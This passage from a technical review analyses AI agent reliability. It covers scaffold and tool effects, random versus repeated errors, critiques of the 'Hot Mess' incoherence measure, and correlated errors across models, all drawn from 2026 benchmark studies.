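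Changing the scaffold can have an equally large effect. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models on 139 questions for general assistants, with three attempts at each question and thinking switched off. Each model worked in three scaffolds:

- **ReAct**, the basic loop of thoughts and actions.
- **Planner-actor-rater**, in which the same model plays three roles: planning, acting and reviewing the result.
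- **Planner-then-executor**, in which the model writes a complete plan without tools and then carries it out.

Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the published counts, compares only the two scaffolds other than ReAct.

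| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions | Harder questions, without ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The gap between ReAct and the planner-actor-rater scaffold narrows from Haiku, the weakest Claude model, to Opus, the strongest, on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. Opus answered 56% correctly with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. Starace concludes that scaffolds will not necessarily matter less as models improve.

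The last column casts doubt on that conclusion. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor. With the same tools, the choice of scaffold still matters a lot for Haiku but hardly at all for Sonnet and Opus. Opus's 28-point gap may therefore come mostly from the difference in tools.

The gap may also be too large, because it excludes runs interrupted by a software fault. The fault affected only Claude models in the two scaffolds with planners, typically after a long history was shortened, so the excluded runs were probably harder than average. If they count as failures, the gap for Opus is 14 points.

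A scaffold can also make a weak model worse. On the easier questions, Haiku's success rate was 46% with ReAct and 23% with planner-then-executor. If Haiku writes bad plans, it would fail more often with a scaffold that commits it to a plan before it has seen any evidence.

The scaffolds with planners recovered from tool errors more often. On the harder questions, runs with at least one tool error still ended in a correct answer 57% of the time with planner-actor-rater, 51% with planner-then-executor and 38% with ReAct. A reviewer or a written plan may help an agent recover, but the scaffolds also had different tools, which could explain the gap.

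### How a tool can add errors

A tool can replace something the agent does badly, but the agent then has to use the tool correctly. Suppose the booking agent misreads the refund conditions on a fraction p of pages. An engineer adds a tool that extracts them as text, and the agent calls it on a fraction w of pages. When it does, it still gets the conditions wrong with probability q, because it made a bad call, received a wrong result or ignored the right one. If the agent calls the tool equally often on easy and difficult pages, its new error rate is

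(1 − w)p + wq = p − w(p − q).

If a model misreads 20% of inputs on its own and 10% with a tool, using the tool on 85% of inputs lowers its overall error rate from 20% to 11.5%. For a better model that misreads only 5% on its own, using the same tool just as often, with the same 10% error rate, would raise the overall rate to 9.25%. The tool helps only if the model makes fewer errors with it than without it, so a capable model gains from it only if it also uses tools more reliably or calls them only when it needs them.

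*Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on simulated robot tasks, with and without a set of more than 100 tools for jobs such as recognising objects, planning routes and controlling an arm. The table shows results averaged across the eight models.

| Tasks | Success without tools | Success with tools | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
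| Navigation | 47% | 83% | 67% |
| Household (EB-ALFRED) | 47% | 78% | 58% |
| Household (EB-Habitat) | 42% | 56% | 24% |
| Manipulation | 26% | 33% | 9% |

Tools helped most with perception and with keeping track of the situation, and least with execution. In navigation, all eight models scored between 80% and 85% with tools, compared with 35% to 62% without them. The scores with tools probably depended more on the tools than on the models, so the tools' limits may have kept all eight models from scoring higher.

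On EB-ALFRED, tools removed more than half of the failures for both a weak and a strong model. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 20% to 72% and Claude 4.6's from 81% to 92%. Qwen3-8B gained 52 points and Claude 4.6 gained 11, largely because Claude 4.6 had fewer failures to begin with.

On manipulation tasks that test spatial understanding, four of the eight models did worse with tools than without. The formula predicts this when q is larger than p. The paper reports an average gain of two points on these tasks, but averaging the models' individual scores gives a loss of about two points.

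Zhou and colleagues also tested the steps of tool use separately. All eight models wrote valid calls at least 94% of the time, so malformed calls are no longer a serious problem in these tests. The models were much worse at recognising when a task required a tool, which they did between 31% and 85% of the time. Given a tool's output, they chose the right next action between 4% and 74% of the time.

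The failed runs show the same weaknesses. Agents ignored a tool's output in 47% of the failures on EB-ALFRED and 43% on EB-Habitat, and did not call a tool they needed in 36% of the navigation failures and 45% of the manipulation failures. These shares may be too high, because all five categories in the analysis concern tool use, with none for a robot that used its tools correctly and then dropped the object. The separate tests also don't match the main results well, since the 4% belongs to Qwen3-8B, the model that gained the most from tools on EB-ALFRED.

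### Do only testable errors disappear?

These results make it possible to examine the argument about automatic tests more closely. It has four steps:

1. Reinforcement learning strengthens the attempts that get a high score.
2. Training needs so many scored attempts that the scores have to come from automatic tests.
3. An error that doesn't change a test's verdict therefore goes uncorrected.
4. As training continues, errors that tests can catch will disappear and the others will remain.

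Training by imitation can have the same bias, since *CLI-Universe* got its best results by keeping only the runs that passed their tests. The argument also fits the models' weak results at judging research proposals and designing AI evaluations.

But errors that tests can catch also persist. Every Terminal-Bench task has a test, yet errors in checking the work still ended about a fifth of the best models' runs. One reason may be that a single result at the end doesn't show which step was wrong. On unfamiliar household tasks in ERA, training with a reward only for success led to a 46% success rate. Adding only rewards for subgoals raised it to 49%, adding only penalties for impossible actions raised it to 47%, and adding both raised it to 60%.

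The fourth step also assumes skills learned from tests don't carry over to other work. *CLI-Universe* provides some evidence that they do. After training only on terminal tasks, the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 46.7% to 58.0% on a test of function calling and from 15.4% to 27.0% on VitaBench, which covers deliveries, shops and travel bookings. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 7.0 points on function calling but only 1.1 on VitaBench, so larger models may transfer more of what they learn. But both benchmarks also have clearly defined goals, so these gains are not yet evidence about open-ended work.

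The best counter-evidence is the steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index, because people judge that work and no automatic test could replace them. Better scaffolds account for some of the rise, and the detailed briefs make the projects easier to judge than a research idea. Still, many errors that no automatic test could catch must have become rarer. Automatic scoring probably affects how quickly errors disappear more than which errors can disappear.

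## Random errors and repeated errors

Some failures disappear when an agent tries the same task again, while others come back every time. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its runs, and each failure is independent of the others. An engineer runs it three times and takes the majority result, which is wrong if at least two runs fail:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

If an agent has a 20% chance of failing each task, independently on each run, a majority vote over three runs lowers the failure rate to 10.4%. But if the agent always fails the same fifth of the tasks and always completes the rest, the vote still fails 20% of the time, no matter how many runs it includes.

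Statisticians call the part of an error that changes from run to run variance, and the consistent part bias. If an agent fails a task with probability f, its error splits into

f = f² + f(1 − f)

where f² is the squared bias and f(1 − f) is the variance. With independent failures at 20%, bias accounts for 4 of the 20 points and variance for 16. If the same fifth of tasks always fails, all 20 points are bias.

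### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is variance. They call this fraction error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

They added up each part over all questions before dividing. A value of 0 means the model's errors never change, and a value of 1 means they are entirely inconsistent. To estimate this value, they usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For programming tasks, they recorded which tests the model's code passed. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probabilities the model gave each option. A model that always favours the same wrong option has high bias, and one that keeps changing its choice has high variance.

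In Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the rise. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate. They did not test why, but they point out that random deviations accumulate over a run unless something corrects them.

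Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on both easy and hard general-knowledge questions. On easy questions, variance fell faster than bias as models grew, so error-incoherence fell. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, and error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend is noisy.

Averaging E answers from one model divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. An agent can rarely average its actions this way, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone and repeated. Letting the models think longer reduced error-incoherence slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4.

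Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Objections to the measure

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that a ratio doesn't show how large the errors are. A model that is almost never wrong is highly "incoherent" if its variance is tiny and its bias is even smaller, and a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly "coherent".

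The pass-or-fail formula shows how misleading this can be. Dividing f(1 − f) by f leaves 1 − f, the success rate. If a model improves from passing every test 20% of the time to passing every test 80% of the time, its error-incoherence rises from 20% to 80%, but the variance is 0.16 in both cases. This arithmetic can't explain everything, because error-incoherence fell on easy questions as models got better at them.

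In the discussion of RobertM's critique, one of the study's researchers conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". Sohl-Dickstein, the senior researcher, replied that the measure is meant to be separate from the total error because it describes what failures look like when they happen.

They also disagree about how model size affects error-incoherence. RobertM notes that in Google's Gemma3 models, it fell with size on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein considers the relationship complex but counts two of three main settings as showing a robust rise. Neither of those two involved ordinary language models doing ordinary tasks. In one, researchers trained small networks to imitate a mathematical procedure, and in the other, people ranked the intelligence and coherence of AI models, animals and organisations. So the evidence that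 larger models are more incoherent is weak, and weaker than the evidence on length.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the finding on length. It argues that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer options look defensible than a short one, so the effect would come from the questions and not from the models. This explanation fits multiple-choice questions better than programming, where the agent has no list of options but longer runs were still more incoherent.

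*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* divides errors in a way that is closer to the four stages. A model may lose track of information it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or wrongly weigh what it knows, and the hot mess paper's measure doesn't separate these. The post proposes repeating the lost information just before the decision, or offering the model a tool for requesting more, to see which failures go away. It reports no results.

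### How often the same task fails again

Repeated runs show directly how much of an agent's failure is random. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 ten times on each task of the desktop benchmark OSWorld. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, on 32 programming cases. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes eight runs of a small programming agent on 128 tasks.

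| Agent | Runs per task | Always succeeded | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, desktop tasks | 10 | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| GLM-5.1, programming | 5 | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| Small agent, programming | 8 | 8% | 27% | 65% |

The small agent's failures are mostly repeated and GLM-5.1's are mostly random, probably because many tasks were too hard for the small agent. The split also depends on the number of runs. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time has a 65% chance of failing it at least once in ten runs, which would move the task to the "sometimes" column.

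In another experiment on OSWorld, with three runs per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of runs and completed 61.2% of tasks all three times. If every task had the same chance of success, it would have completed only 35% of them all three times, so its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. The 70.2% and 61.2% figures imply that variance makes up between 15% and 30% of its error. The range is almost the same for GPT-5 and Kimi 2.5, which succeeded less often. Claude succeeded in at least two of the three runs on at most 75% of tasks, so taking the majority result of three runs would raise its success rate by less than five points.

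Some repeated failures come from the benchmark, because a faulty checker, like those Dong and colleagues found in their audit, rejects the same correct work every time.

### Why an agent succeeds once and fails the next time

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three possible causes: randomness, ambiguous instructions and changing plans.

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The researchers set it to zero and removed the small calculation differences caused by a server handling several requests at once. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one small model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third. All three still completed some tasks in one run but not in the next, presumably because the desktop behaves slightly differently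 from run to run. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude's share from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Without the special server set-up, runs at a temperature of zero can vary even more. In *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests agents on web development, 11.5% of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail across two supposedly identical sets of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues, cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), found that runs diverge within the first few percent of their text. They calculated that detecting a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark. Single-run scores on that benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across 60,000 runs, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), so many published differences between agents could be due to chance.

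Clearer instructions helped more consistently than removing randomness. The researchers rewrote each task to state what the checker would look for. In other versions, the agent could retry up to five times after a failure, either with no explanation or with feedback from a simulated user about what was missing.

| Completed in all three runs | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
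| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries without explanation | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Both the rewritten instructions and the feedback drew on the checker, which real users don't have. But users know what they want, and the agent could ask them.

Setting the plan in advance didn't reliably help. When a model wrote one plan from the instructions and the first screenshot and reused it in every run, results were about the same or slightly better. Plans drawn from earlier runs, with the successful runs marked, raised GPT-5 from 57.6% to 65.1% after two rounds, while Claude fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that varying plans are a key cause of unreliability, which fits the results for GPT-5 better than those for Claude.

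### Consistency and average success

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released over 24 months. The models attempted general-assistant questions from GAIA and customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. Average success rose steadily, but an overall reliability score rose much less. This score combines how similar an agent's results, actions and costs are across runs, how well it handles rewording and faults, and how well its confidence predicts success.

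They argue that greater capability ensures reliability only when accuracy is nearly perfect. Below that level, two agents with the same success rate can fail very differently. One may always fail on the same tasks, which people can learn not to give it, while the other fails unpredictably.

However, part of the slow growth comes from how they score consistency. If an agent completes a task in a fraction p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This equals 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails. Weak agents therefore start with a high score, which leaves less room for improvement. The scoring may also help explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, though Rabanser and colleagues suggest larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways.

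Because (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), the average variance is a quarter of the difference between 1 and the consistency score. This makes it possible to separate random from repeated failures for the agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the same team's results. The table does so for six of the 15 agents.

| Average success | Consistency of results | Failed runs | Variance (random) | Squared bias (repeated) |
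|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 83% | 5 points | 78 points |
| 44.2% | 0.68 | 56% | 8 points | 48 points |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 50% | 11 points | 38 points |
| 71.1% | 0.71 | 29% | 7 points | 22 points |
| 79.0% | 0.87 | 21% | 3 points | 18 points |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 20% | 4 points | 16 points |

With only five runs per task, the split understates the random part by about a fifth, and the columns don't always add up because of rounding. It is still fairly clear that repeated errors shrink throughout, while random errors first become more common as tasks move from impossible to possible, then rarer as agents master them. Most of the error is repeated even in the best agents.

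These figures cover only whether the agent succeeded. The steps it takes vary more from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. They also found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall on GAIA than their predecessors.

### When different models make the same mistake

If one model always makes a certain mistake, an engineer might poll several different models instead. This helps only if their mistakes differ. For N answers whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent answers that would be equally useful is

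N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the correlation (r) between small models' rough numerical estimates. It was 0.91 between answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models are worth about 1.65.

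Larger models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong option much more often than they would by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Weak models may partly explain the vote's lower score.

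All three studies tested question answering, not agents. The closest evidence on agents' work comes from *OSReward*, which found that AI judges tend to be wrong about the same runs.

### Random and repeated errors by stage

No study appears to have rerun agents many times and sorted both their occasional and repeated failures by stage. The available evidence is indirect but suggests that every stage produces some repeated errors.

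In perception, a second look often confirms the first mistake, as it did in half of the misses that remained with Phoulady and Phoulady's two-pass method. Agents also largely repeat their errors when predicting their own success, since nearly all the models tested were overconfident. Planning produces both repeated and random errors. DeepSeek repeated a wrong multiplication in Roig's office tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues found that the order of agents' actions varied, which suggests that plans also change from run to run.

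Majority voting barely helped with the running sum, so execution slips such as a wrong addition may not be independent, even though they seem the most likely errors to be random. For checking, we have no comparison of repeated runs.

*SWE-NFI* (2026) comes closest to showing where the variation between runs arises. It covers programming tasks such as making software faster without changing what it does. Most of the variation arose before the benchmark measured the improvement itself, but the benchmark's steps don't correspond to perception, prediction, planning or execution.

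A direct test would run each task many times, with and without the correct output of one stage. The clarified instructions on OSWorld come close to this for understanding the goal. They raised GPT-5's average success by 10.5 points but narrowed the gap between its average success and its success in all three runs by only 1.7 points. Most of the failures they removed were therefore probably repeated. Claude's average rose by 2.9 points and its gap narrowed by 3.2, which suggests mostly random failures. Misunderstanding the goal may therefore be a repeated error in one model and a random error in another.
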